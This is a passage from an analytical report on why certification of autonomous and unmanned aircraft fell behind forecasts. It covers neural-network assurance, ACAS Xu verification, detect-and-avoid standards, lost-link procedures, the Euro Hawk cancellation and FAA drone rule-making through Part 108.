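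If the program runs a neural network, most of its code multiplies numbers, adds them and passes the results to the next layer. An engineer can trace all of those lines to a requirement to run the network, and a few inputs will exercise every statement. But the same tests would achieve the same coverage if someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, which would make the network useless. Training sets the weights, and they determine the behaviour that matters. Each weight affects the response to many inputs, and no requirement specifies its value.

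The joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee that is writing an aviation standard for machine learning sees the same gap. Its slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explain that people cannot directly understand the design of a learned model or trace its details to what the aircraft needs.

Stricter coverage rules would not help much. In a common type of network, each node either passes on a positive number or outputs zero, so testers could record which nodes were active in each test. A small network with three layers of 50 nodes has up to 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, combinations of active and inactive nodes. Many can never occur, but no test programme could cover a meaningful share of the rest.

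Neural networks are difficult to certify because developers expect them to give some wrong answers, and nobody can list those answers in advance. A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can usually correct the faulty lines, but retraining a network to fix one error may create others elsewhere. The difficulty is not random behaviour. Pai points out that a network which has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, whether that answer is right or wrong, although EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of its AI working group, calls AI systems "fundamentally non-deterministic".

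Pai therefore treats wrong answers as failures that occur with some probability. That probability is the sum of the chances of meeting each input that the network gets wrong, so it depends on where the aircraft flies as well as on the network. A runway detector that fails in snow would be much less likely to fail in Arizona than in Norway.

This approach brings back the failure probabilities that software standards had left out. Pai expects regulators to give learned components a numerical target as well as a development level, but found no guidance on how to turn such a target into a requirement for the network. His example is a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a No Entry sign. The safety analysis allows its learned component to miss a sign about twice in 10,000 flights, and the network has 12 camera images to spot it in. The network's average score on single images does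 not show how often it would miss the sign in all 12, because pictures of the same sign in the same glare are far from independent, and a network that misses the first may well miss the rest. If the images were independent and one detection were enough, a network that missed the sign in half of all images would miss it in all 12 only once in 4,096 attempts, which is close to the target.

### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

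Mathematical proof can cover inputs that no tester thought of, and researchers have applied it most fully to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that recommends turns when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers originally built it without machine learning. They modelled an encounter as a sequence of choices with uncertain results, and computed a score for every possible recommendation in every situation. The system looks up its situation in the resulting table and picks the recommendation with the highest score.

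*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original calculations behind this family of systems fill hundreds of gigabytes. The table for horizontal manoeuvres still takes up more than two gigabytes after its designers thinned it out by a factor of about 180, but a current flight management computer has only half a gigabyte of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less space.

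They then checked ten safety properties of early versions of these networks with a program called Reluplex. A property is a rule that must hold for every input in some range. One such rule might be that the network never recommends a left turn when another aircraft is close by on the left. A flight test or simulation tries one encounter at a time, but Reluplex checks all the encounters in the range together. It either confirms the rule or finds a case that breaks it.

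A successful proof of this kind is stronger than any amount of testing, but only for the rule being checked. A network could satisfy all ten rules and still give bad advice in an encounter that none of them covers. The method also works only on small networks, because computing time grows exponentially with network size. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of several verification tools for collision avoidance, which found none that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

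A later group tried to show that a network agreed with the table everywhere. They divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes and checked whether the network could ever recommend something inconsistent with the table in each box. Where they could not rule this out, they stored the original table entries for the aircraft to use instead of the network. They called this combination a safety net. The best networks agreed with the table about 95 or 96 per cent of the time, so the stored entries took up very little memory. However, the group fixed the speeds of both aircraft and covered only one value of the time remaining before their closest approach.

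Christensen and colleagues ran their networks on every point in the tables of simplified, publicly available versions of the system and stored a correction for each wrong answer. The networks were right at least 97 per cent of the time, and the corrections made the combined system match the tables exactly. The match holds only at the listed points, whereas the earlier group's proof covered the space between them. The tables for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger than those Christensen's group compressed.

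Neither project shows that the table itself gives good advice. Littlewood and Strigini had pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong. The ACAS Xu table depends on assumptions about how other aircraft move and how accurately sensors measure them, and a network that copies the table perfectly will also copy any mistakes in it.

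ACAS Xu is also an unusually favourable case, because a right answer already existed for every entry in the table. No such table exists for a camera that looks for other aircraft, because nobody can write down, for every possible arrangement of pixels, whether the picture contains an aeroplane. Researchers can still prove narrower things about a vision network, such as that slightly brightening a given picture will not change its answer, but this kind of proof does not show that the answer was right.

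### Learning assurance

EASA replaces the missing trace with learning assurance, in which the developer justifies the data, the training and the finished model because nobody can justify the individual weights.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts of the system. EASA's version is a W, with an extra descent and climb for the learning. Developers begin with requirements for the learned function, collect data, train a model and test it on data not used in training. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because conversion may change how numbers are rounded or remove parts of the network. Finally, they check the installed function against the original requirements.

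The process depends on a precise description of the conditions in which the function must work, which engineers call its operational design domain. For a system that finds runways, this might include the time of day, visibility, runway markings and the angle of approach. The domain determines what data the developer must collect and when the aircraft may use the function. If the description leaves out low sun on a wet runway, the training data and tests may contain no pictures of it, and even excellent test results will not reveal the omission.

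In comments to the training publisher Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said that training, validation and test data must all represent the conditions in the domain. Developers would have to record where the data came from, check their quality and keep the sets independent. Independence matters because a network can do well on pictures it has effectively memorised. Hundreds of frames from a single landing are also much weaker evidence than the same number from different landings.

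Even with perfect data, a developer who wants 95 per cent confidence that a network errs on fewer than one case in 100,000 needs about 300,000 independent test cases with no errors. For one in a billion, the developer needs three billion. EASA also asks for mathematical bounds on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on those it has already seen. These bounds are also probabilistic, and they assume that the new inputs come from the same conditions as the old ones. Learning assurance can therefore support a fairly convincing case for a function whose failure is a nuisance, but it offers no obvious way to show that a network working alone meets the target for catastrophic failures.

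The usual answer is to pair the network with a separate monitor that checks whether the aircraft is still inside the operating domain and whether the network's output is plausible. If either check fails, the monitor switches to a simpler backup that engineers can develop under DO-178C. Most of the safety proof then depends on the monitor and backup. The FAA (2024) calls this approach runtime assurance and lists it among the research supporting its AI roadmap. The ACAS Xu safety net is an especially clear example.

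Monitors work best when bad outputs are easy to recognise. A monitor can easily reject a command to bank at 80 degrees, but a camera system that has missed another aircraft reports an empty sky, as it does most of the time. Catching that error takes another source of information, such as radar. The backup must also be able to finish the flight safely. A pilot can ignore the failed system and look out of the window, and a small drone over a field can descend. An airliner with no pilot would need a backup that can fly it to a runway and land, and building that backup would already mean building a large part of an autonomous aircraft.

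### Turning the method into rules

The joint committee of EUROCAE's Working Group 114 and SAE's G-34 started work in 2019. It published a statement of concerns about the existing standards in April 2021 and a taxonomy of terms in December 2024. The standard, which will carry the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983, is still a draft. SAE members submitted about 1,800 comments in a first ballot that ended in April 2025. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August.

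The publication date has slipped twice in about a year and a half. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. By August 2025 the committee's target was June 2026, after a second SAE ballot planned for March. EUROCAE's page now lists the date as 31 December 2026, and the group is due to meet on 7 December. Supporting material, including a report on example uses, is due in mid-2027.

Publication would help some applicants a good deal, but mostly those with modest products. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The committee says developers cannot use it for software more critical than level C, the level for major failures, so it would not cover a learned function that could cause a crash by itself. The committee plans a second issue to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system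 learns by trial and error. In the plans it showed the FAA, the committee gave no date for that issue and did not say whether it would lift the limit on criticality.

EASA's rulemaking has similar limits. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act and sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Applicants would have to classify a system by how much authority it has, assess its risks, define its operating domain and monitor its performance in service. EASA told Halldale that it had deliberately limited how critical the first systems may be and ruled out learning during operation. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, but not the Level 3 systems that an autonomous aircraft would need. EASA explored Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI in draft guidance released in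 June 2026.

Applicants cannot use the general specifications until EASA connects them to its existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic control. The second proposal, which was still outstanding in September, is meant to make that connection. EASA had planned to issue it in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to more than the timetable. It told Halldale that systems whose processing people cannot understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that AI should meet the same standards as everything else on board. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, because no amount of test data makes their weights understandable. EASA is prepared to accept other evidence instead, at least where the consequences of failure are limited. The association's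 position has some force for the most critical functions, where test data cannot substitute for understanding because it cannot establish a low enough failure rate.

The FAA published its AI roadmap in the summer of 2024, more than four years after EASA's first. The Air Current described a 31-page document with seven guiding principles and no real surprises. One principle is to avoid describing AI as if it were a person. Another is to distinguish "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. Testing a system that changes in flight gives only limited evidence of how it will behave later. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends fixed models for early applications.

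The roadmap also supports the first explanation. In it, the FAA acknowledged that aviation had no method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. NASA researcher Neogi (2024) had gone further at an FAA meeting that March, arguing in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* that the lack of suitable assurance was making development uneconomic and delaying the use of machine learning in safety-critical systems. This is an expert's judgement, and it does not include a measurement of the delay, but it comes from someone working on the problem rather than a manufacturer explaining a missed date.

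In the meantime, American applicants have to negotiate with the FAA. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the agency wanted companies using AI to tell it early and discuss a path to certification, and that it intended to be directly involved in their projects. Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser shows that this approach can work without a published standard, at least for a function that the pilot can ignore.

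### Delayed aircraft that did not need machine learning

Most of the delayed aircraft did not depend on learned functions, which is the main objection to this explanation. The air taxis that Uber, Joby and Vertical promised all had a pilot in the cockpit. Drones can deliver parcels along preprogrammed routes. Congress's deadlines for drones expired in 2014 and 2015, several years before the joint committee existed. Of the forecasts scored earlier, only those for EASA's first AI approval and Daedalean's traffic detector were specifically about approving machine learning. A company that avoids machine learning can use DO-178C today, because the new standard leaves conventional software under the existing standards.

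The objection is decisive for piloted air taxis, because they do not need a standard for neural networks and so cannot have been delayed by the lack of one.

DO-178C gives developers a way to show that software meets its requirements, but it does not supply those requirements. An autopilot's job of holding an altitude is easy to specify. An aircraft without a pilot needs software to do the pilot's whole job, and nobody has an accepted specification of everything a pilot does. Suppose an engine fails at night near a town. The pilot may have to choose between a dark field and a lit road with cars on it, while considering the wind, possible power lines and how far the aircraft can glide. Engineers can write conventional code that makes this choice and trace every line to a requirement, but a regulator would still have to decide whether the requirements covered enough situations and gave acceptable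 answers.

EASA told Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 that developers may struggle to describe the behaviour of data-driven systems fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. Pilots' behaviour is similarly hard to describe this way, because they learn partly from examples and experience. Replacing a neural network with ordinary rules makes the program readable, but developers still don't know all the rules it needs.

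Developers can shorten the specification by narrowing what the aircraft has to do. A cargo aircraft that flies between a few surveyed airports, in a limited range of weather, with a person on the ground to handle unusual events, needs far fewer rules than an airliner that can divert almost anywhere. Conventional methods may well be enough for such an aircraft. If so, the remaining obstacle is agreeing on what the aircraft must do without the pilot's judgement, which is at least as much a problem of replacing the pilot as of proving that the software works.

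Daedalean's proposed emergency landing system is therefore the clearest support for the strict form of the first explanation, because EASA had no way to approve it. The system might still have been late even with a route to approval, since Daedalean's less critical traffic detector had one and also missed its date.

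## The case that nothing could yet replace the pilot

The second explanation is that regulators had nothing complete to approve, because engineers had not yet built a replacement for everything a pilot does. If so, a better method of proof would only have shown sooner that the aircraft were not ready. This explanation accounts for more of the missed dates than the first, because it also applies to drones without machine learning, which still have no pilot on board to look out of the window.

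### What the rules leave to the person on board

Aviation law developed around aircraft with a pilot in the cockpit, and it gives the pilot several jobs without saying how to do them. The US National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) concluded that the rules implicitly assume that people, mainly pilots and air traffic controllers, provide all of the aviation system's intelligence.

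The best-known of these jobs is keeping clear of other aircraft. Pilots must watch for traffic even when a controller is separating them from it. Airliners also carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), but it detects only aircraft with transponders, which are radios that reply automatically to its signals. Some gliders and older light aircraft have no transponder, so pilots have to spot them by eye.

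Talking to controllers is easier to replace if there is a pilot on the ground, who can usually speak through the aircraft's radio. An aircraft with no pilot anywhere would have to understand spoken instructions and query the ones that made no sense. Controllers could instead send it text messages, as they already do for some routine instructions to airliners. Text works well over an ocean, but much less well near a busy runway, where instructions come every few seconds.

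Engineers have replaced part of the pilot's judgement of weather. Radar can find storms and other sensors can detect ice, but something still has to decide whether to go around, turn back or wait. A pilot on the ground can make that decision if the radar picture arrives, but the National Research Council warned that demand for radio capacity would peak during departures and arrivals. EUROCAE has described what drones flying very low need to detect, including dangerous weather, wildlife and people. However, *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) found EUROCAE's requirements for these hazards less concrete than those for other traffic. Many drone operators don't fly in bad weather.

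The pilot's hardest job to replace is handling failures that nobody listed in advance. In January 2009 US Airways Flight 1549 hit geese over New York and lost nearly all thrust in both engines at about 2,800 feet. The checklist for a double engine failure was written for a much higher altitude, where the crew would have time to complete it. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, long before the checklist called for it. This kept electrical power and flight-control protections working while he landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

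In a remotely piloted aircraft, a crew on the ground does this job, but they cannot hear the engines or smell smoke. Nobody has a general way to do it in an autonomous aircraft, which gives developers another reason to restrict where and when the aircraft flies.

### Giving "well clear" a number

Detect-and-avoid equipment takes over the pilot's duty to see other aircraft and keep away from them. Its designers needed a minimum safe distance, but American regulations do not specify one. They require pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft and, when giving way, to pass "well clear" of them.

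Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes (2011), in *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation*, thought that "well clear" was probably left vague deliberately, to leave room for the pilot's judgement. But software needs a definite boundary, and without one testers cannot count how often a system breaks the rule. An FAA workshop had suggested that aircraft were well clear if they were far enough apart not to set off a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. Under that definition, the required distance would have depended on which collision-avoidance system each aircraft carried, and would have changed whenever somebody introduced a new one.

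Weibel and colleagues proposed working backwards from the risk of collision. They simulated ten million encounters, using a model built from a year of American radar data, and assumed that neither aircraft would react to the other. For each relative position, they counted how often the two went on to pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, the usual definition of a near mid-air collision. When the other aircraft was at the same height and 4,000 feet straight ahead, this happened 10 per cent of the time. The region where the risk was at least 5 per cent extended about 8,000 feet ahead but only about 200 feet above.

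A simulation like this shows how risky each position is, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A research panel coordinated work by NASA, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force, and then revised its proposal after comments from the FAA and RTCA. *Low-SWAP Detect and Avoid* (2019), a Lincoln Laboratory presentation, dates the resulting definition for large drones to 2015. As Thipphavong, Cone and Lee (2017), in *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, set it out, a drone is no longer well clear when three things are true at once:

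- the aircraft are less than 450 feet apart in height;
- on their present courses, they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally;
- the "modified tau", roughly the time left until they are closest, is 35 seconds or less.

Ordinary tau is distance divided by closing speed. It works badly when two aircraft are flying almost side by side. At 4,000 feet apart and closing at 10 knots, they have nearly four minutes left by this measure, but one turn could bring them together much sooner. The modified version corrects for this:

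τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

Here r is the horizontal distance, c is the closing speed and D is 4,000 feet. Inside 4,000 feet, the formula no longer applies and the time counts as zero. Two aircraft closing head-on at 250 knots reach the 35-second limit when they are about 15,800 feet, or 2.6 nautical miles, apart. At 10 knots, they reach it at about 4,300 feet.

The required separation distance is partly a convention. A European standard uses half a nautical mile horizontally and 500 feet vertically in most encounters, while the American standard for smaller, slower drones uses 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. Either standard would give engineers specific distances to design for, which they lacked before.

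### How the equipment keeps its distance

A detect-and-avoid system first has to find the other aircraft. It can receive signals from transponders and ADS-B, which broadcasts an aircraft's own position, but it needs radar or cameras to find aircraft that transmit nothing. It then predicts both flight paths and warns the remote pilot if the two aircraft will come too close.

The American standard has three levels of alert, the most serious being a warning to manoeuvre at once. For each level, it defines a zone where the system must alert, one where it must not, and one in between where it may. Unnecessary alerts also reduce safety. In NASA's tests near airports, reported in *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*, the definition designed for cruising flight set off so many alerts that pilots were worse at telling which mattered. They reacted more slowly and lost separation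 more often, so the standard needed different thresholds near airports.

The system also has to work with TCAS on the other aircraft. If an airliner's crew receives a TCAS instruction to climb, the drone must not climb as well. Thipphavong and colleagues simulated 1.3 million encounters to find out when a drone's system should stop suggesting changes of height unless it had received the airliner's TCAS instruction. An earlier draft of the rule left gaps in which TCAS could issue an instruction before the rule took effect. The version that RTCA's committee accepted applies when the aircraft are less than 50 seconds from their closest approach and either less than 800 feet apart in height or less than 50 seconds from being at the same height.

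Developers measure the benefit of a detect-and-avoid system by simulating the same encounters with and without it, then dividing the probability of a near collision with the system by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.1 means that the system prevents nine out of ten near collisions. Engineers can build realistic encounters from decades of radar records, which makes detect and avoid much easier to test than a pilot's judgement in general.

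### From SC-203 to SC-228

RTCA's first committee on unmanned aircraft, Special Committee 203, worked for more than nine years without reaching consensus on minimum performance standards. RTCA blamed the unusual difficulty of the subject and the size of the project, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014).

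In March 2013 RTCA replaced it with Special Committee 228, which had the narrower task of writing detailed standards for detect and avoid and for the radio link to the ground, starting with large drones at higher altitudes. AIN (2015) reported that the committee produced interim documents in 2015 and expected to finish the following summer. Aerospace America dates the finished detect-and-avoid standard, DO-365, to May 2017, at least eight months late.

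| Standard | Date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| DO-365 | May 2017 | Staying well clear, for drones over 55 pounds flying under instrument rules |
| DO-386 | December 2020 | ACAS Xu, which also handles last-moment collision avoidance |
| DO-365C | September 2022 | The third revision; by then the standard also covered flight near airports and worked with ACAS Xu |
| ASTM F3442-25 | May 2025 | The current standard for smaller drones, typically below about 1,200 feet |

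The second committee took just over four years to do what the first had failed to do in nine. This suggests that part of the delay came from trying to settle everything at once rather than from the engineering. But the comparison favours the second committee, which could build on nine years of discussion and received a numerical definition of "well clear" halfway through its work.

In June 2018 NASA's Ikhana, a relative of the military Reaper, became the first large drone to fly through American civil airspace without a chase plane, a crewed aircraft that follows a drone to look out for traffic. It relied instead on detect-and-avoid equipment based on the committee's work. RTCA said at the time that the flight would help make safe routine flights possible.

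The standards cover the pilot's task of seeing other aircraft much more fully than the task of deciding how to respond. DO-365 relies on a person on the ground to respond to the alerts. ACAS Xu can produce the signals needed for an automatic manoeuvre, but according to the 2025 review its standard does not cover the manoeuvre itself.

### When the ground pilot disappears

A remotely piloted aircraft has "lost link" when its radio connection to the pilot fails, whether for a second or much longer. The Inspector General's audit gives two examples. In August 2010 a software problem cut the US Navy's contact with an unmanned helicopter, which flew into restricted airspace around Washington. In March 2012 another drone lost its link for several minutes at 20,000 feet and descended 1,000 feet without permission.

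No radio link is reliable enough for the aircraft to depend on it completely. If a link failed only once in 1,000 flight hours, but every failure led to a fatal crash, crashes would be a million times more frequent than the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A better radio could close only a little of that gap, so the aircraft has to be able to continue without its remote pilot.

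The operator normally programs a plan for losing the control link before take-off and gives it to air traffic control. If the link fails, the aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400 to tell controllers. It may hold its course for a few minutes in case the link returns, then fly to an agreed point and circle there. If the link is still down, it flies home or to another airport and lands itself. Some drones instead fly to an empty area and come down there.

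Even a simple plan for a lost link requires automatic navigation and landing, and enough fuel to finish the route. The aircraft must also make some decisions itself, because the planned route may run through a thunderstorm that formed after take-off, or another aircraft may cross it. If the detect-and-avoid system can only advise the pilot, nobody will act on its advice once the link is lost. A remotely piloted aircraft therefore needs some autonomy to stay safe when no human can correct its mistakes.

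Controllers also have to know what the aircraft will do. In a 2012 simulation described in the audit, adding four drones to the traffic around small and medium-sized airports significantly affected safety, efficiency and workload. When links failed, controllers did not fully understand the possible conflicts, and more aircraft had to abandon their landings.

### Euro Hawk and Access 5

Germany's Euro Hawk is probably the best-known example of an unmanned aircraft that flew but could not get certified. It was a version of the Global Hawk, an American high-altitude drone, fitted with German equipment for intercepting radio signals. In January 2007 the defence ministry gave a $559 million contract to a joint venture of Northrop Grumman and the European company EADS, according to AIN's *Germany Cancels Further Euro Hawk Procurement* (2013). The first aircraft arrived in July 2011, and Germany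 planned to buy four more for delivery between 2015 and 2017.

DW reported that the aircraft lost radio contact with the ground for several minutes on its delivery flight. By the end of that year the ministry had learned that permission to fly would cost another €500 million to €600 million. DW's *Chronicle* records a successful six-hour test flight in early 2013. That May the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, cancelled the programme. Federal auditors put the money already spent at €668 million.

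The auditors mainly blamed management. One of them, Angelika Bauch, told the parliamentary inquiry that there had been "no proper expert oversight" and that the ministry should have considered cancelling the project as early as 2009, according to DW's *Auditor slams Euro Hawk project* (2013). The Bundestag debated the inquiry's report on 2 September 2013, three weeks before an election, and each side blamed the other's ministers. The governing parties quoted a 2001 warning from the head of the armed forces that much remained to be done before any unmanned aircraft could fly in controlled airspace. The opposition said that de Maizière had received several papers describing the problems and failed to act.

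Euro Hawk is weaker evidence for the second explanation than it first appears. It had no detect-and-avoid system, but a German delegation told a conference in December 2012 that this seemed acceptable. Omid Nouripour, a Green member of the inquiry, pointed out that the ministry had reportedly given up seeking approval for general air traffic, and that it had not obtained even the easier approval.

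Much of the trouble was missing paperwork, which equipment for detecting other aircraft would not have fixed. DW reported that construction documents were missing for about 120 components. Spatz wrote in *Euro Hawk* that the American partners either could not supply documents needed for German certification or were not allowed to. He belonged to a governing party and had a political reason to blame the original deal, but the missing documents support his account.

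Later events also point to more than one cause. Italy's military authority certified NATO's version of the Global Hawk in 2019, although the aircraft still needed reserved airspace to climb and descend. Germany chose a related American drone, the Triton, to carry the equipment. According to a 2017 Bundestag paper, Northrop Grumman had developed an avoidance system for the Triton and promised to hand over the documents withheld last time, and the military's aviation office had made a positive initial forecast about certification. In 2020 the ministry dropped the Triton as well, because it doubted the drone would meet European airspace requirements in time, and chose piloted business jets.

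NASA started its Access 5 programme in 2004 with drone manufacturers, the FAA and the Defense Department, and planned to spend about $100 million on the first stages. It aimed to give high-altitude drones routine access to American airspace within five years. The drones would first fly above about 40,000 feet, where there is little traffic, and later as low as 18,000. NASA stopped the programme in early 2006 because it was moving its aeronautics budget towards basic research.

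Access 5 lost its funding after less than two years, so its end is not evidence that the technology was impossible. Its five-year target still looks unrealistic, because even with full funding it would have reached its 2009 deadline six years before American engineers agreed on a numerical definition of "well clear".

### The barriers of 2014

The National Research Council's 2014 study listed 14 barriers to autonomy in civil aviation. It gave no dates for them, so it has no slip ratio, but the list can be read as a forecast of what would hold back autonomous aircraft. The table shows what has happened to seven of the barriers most relevant to replacing the pilot.

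| Barrier | The problem in 2014 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace access | Unmanned aircraft needed special permission to fly among other traffic | Gone for most flights by small drones kept in sight; largely remains for big ones |
| Equivalent safety | Rules focused on people aboard | Much reduced for small drones, which regulators assess by the risk to others |
| Communications | Too little radio capacity | Reduced by new link standards and, in the US, frequencies reserved for drone control |
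| Sensing and perception | Machines struggled to identify what they detected | Radar and camera standards exist; no announced approval of a learned traffic detector |
| Certification process | No accepted way to certify highly autonomous systems | The FAA has certified a few small drones, but no autonomous passenger aircraft |
| Verification and validation | Methods could not cope with advanced systems | European guidance covers AI that assists or works with people; guidance on AI acting alone is a draft |
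| Adaptive decision-making | No accepted practice for systems that change as they learn | Remains; the draft industry standard excludes learning in service |

The council singled out four barriers as particularly challenging: the certification process, verification, adaptive decision-making and trust in adaptive systems. All four still stand for passenger aircraft. They mostly concern how to show that a system is safe, so the council's forecast supports the first explanation at least as much as the second.

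For the narrower problem of getting drones into shared airspace, the council named three challenges as the most daunting: detect and avoid, the vulnerability of the command link, and fitting drones into air traffic control. Engineers have made the most progress on detect and avoid, which was also the easiest of the three to quantify. Link failures are still unavoidable, but better automation makes them less dangerous.

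The council also expected public resistance. In a 2011 survey it cited, 63 per cent of respondents supported autonomous cargo aircraft with nobody aboard, but only 8 per cent supported passenger aircraft without a pilot. Support for autonomous passenger aircraft rose to 77 per cent if a pilot was on board and could intervene. Respondents seem to have wanted a pilot more for emergencies than for routine flying.

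### Ready to fly, but not to be approved

In April 2001 a Global Hawk flew from California to Australia in a little under a day, following a programmed route and landing automatically while people on the ground monitored it. Germany gave up on certifying its own version 12 years later. If the second explanation means that no machine could fly an aircraft from one place to another, it was wrong before most of the missed forecasts were made.

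The claim that nothing could yet replace the pilot is more plausible for unusual events. Most demonstrations take place on normal days, when an airline pilot does little that automation could not do. Readiness for approval depends on the rare days, including those when the link fails, the weather worsens and another aircraft appears without a transponder. A system that handled those days badly would support the claim, while one that handled them well without anyone being able to show it would suggest that the obstacle was proving safety. A successful demonstration does not establish which of these is true.

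Detect and avoid allows a better test, because it is the one missing function that later got an accepted standard, in May 2017. If it had been the main obstacle, large drones should have been flying routinely within a few years. More than nine years after the standard, they are still not fully integrated into American airspace. The equipment was necessary, but other things were evidently missing too.

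The history of "well clear" also suggests that regulators were not just waiting for engineers. Radar could detect other aircraft long before 2015, but nobody could build a system to meet a separation requirement that had no numerical definition. Engineers ran the simulations used to set the number, but the FAA and the standards committee had to agree on it.

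## The case that regulators and rule-making were slow

Companies that miss their certification dates often blame the regulator, and the third explanation is that they are largely right. On this view, some of the aircraft were ready, but the agencies took too long to write rules and process applications. American drones are a good test of this because Congress set legal deadlines for them, and government auditors have checked several times whether the FAA met those deadlines. Small drones were also on sale throughout, so the FAA was not waiting for manufacturers to develop them.

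### What Congress ordered in 2012

The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 had 17 provisions on unmanned aircraft, each with a deadline. By June 2014, when the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General published its audit, nine of the deadlines had passed. The FAA had carried out all nine provisions, but most of them late. The delays ranged from a little over two months, for guidance on government drones, to nearly 17 months, for choosing six test sites. Officials already expected to miss the August 2014 deadline for the small-drone rule, and the auditors concluded that the FAA would also miss the September 2015 deadline for integration.

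Other parts of government caused some of the delay. The White House budget office demanded substantial changes to the FAA's five-year drone roadmap. The comprehensive plan for integration reached Congress nine months late because other departments had to review it first. Congress gave the test sites no money, and the FAA said it therefore could not tell them what to study.

The FAA's own organisation caused further delay. It created an office for drones in March 2012, but that office and the air traffic staff took well over a year to agree on who was responsible for what. Regional inspectors took assignments from the new office but reported to regional managers, who wanted them for other work. The office had lost six people since November 2012 and said it needed 20 more.

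The most serious gap was in certification, where the FAA had no design standards for civil unmanned aircraft. Manufacturers could not find out what to build, and the agency could not certify new designs normally. It had approved two drones, the ScanEagle and the Puma, in July 2013, but only under a rule for putting surplus military aircraft to civilian use.

The auditors thought that better management alone would not have been enough. The experts they interviewed named detect and avoid as the most pressing technical challenge, and the FAA could hardly finish its design standards until there was agreement on what that equipment must do. The audit is therefore evidence for the second explanation as well as the third.

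In its reply to the auditors, the FAA said that the Act required "safe – not full – integration" by September 2015. The forecast's score depends on what counts as safe integration. If a few closely controlled operations qualify, the FAA arguably met the deadline. But the same Act ordered a final rule on integrating all unmanned aircraft by December 2015, which is hard to reconcile with such a modest aim. Measured against that provision, the slip ratio is already more than 3.8, compared with more than 4 for full integration.

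### Part 107 and flying by exception

The FAA had planned to propose a rule for small drones in June 2011, eight months before the Act took effect. It published the proposal in February 2015 and the final rule, known as Part 107, in June 2016. The public had nothing to comment on for the first 44 of the 60 months between the planned proposal date and the final rule. Officials told the auditors that the main cause of the later delay was concern about privacy, which Congress had also ordered the FAA to study. The public's worry about cameras on drones was real, but it had little to do with whether the drones were safe.

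Part 107 allows drones under 55 pounds to fly without individual approval if the operator can see them. To fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), an operator must apply for a waiver and explain, among other things, how the drone will avoid other aircraft. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 of these waivers, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) also reports that seven drone companies have the type of operating certificate that charter airlines hold.

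These approvals weaken the third explanation, because companies with a good enough case could fly without a general rule. Amazon started its regular deliveries in 2022, while the FAA was still drafting one. But each new applicant has to make its own case, which suits a large company with a regulatory department much better than a small firm that inspects power lines.

### Where the months went on Part 108

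Part 108 would replace most of this with a general rule for BVLOS flight. The FAA's proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025). Wisk's air taxi and the converted Caravans are far too heavy, so adopting Part 108 earlier would not have put them into service.

The FAA's proposal does settle who is accountable once a machine makes most of the decisions, which EASA had not worked out. The operating company would be responsible. It would train its own staff, and nobody would need an individual pilot's certificate.

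The FAA set up an advisory committee in June 2021, with members from Amazon, the delivery company Wing and other aviation organisations. The committee made 70 recommendations the following March, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In May 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to publish a proposal and 16 months from its publication to issue the final rule.

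The FAA missed the first of those dates, 16 September 2024. In June 2025 President Trump ordered it to publish the proposal by 6 July and the final rule by 1 February 2026. It published the proposal on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months after Congress's deadline and a month after the president's. It also missed the February deadline for the final rule.

The FAA sent the final text of its Part 108 rule to the White House on 10 July 2026, according to Harrison (2026) in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews important federal rules before agencies may publish them. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that OIRA was still reviewing the rule on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline.

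| Stage | Dates | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | June 2021 to March 2022 | 9 |
| FAA prepares the proposal | March 2022 to August 2025 | 41 |
| First comment period | August to October 2025 | 2 |
| FAA considers comments and writes the final rule | October 2025 to July 2026 | 9 |
| White House review | From July 2026; unfinished on 3 December | 5 |

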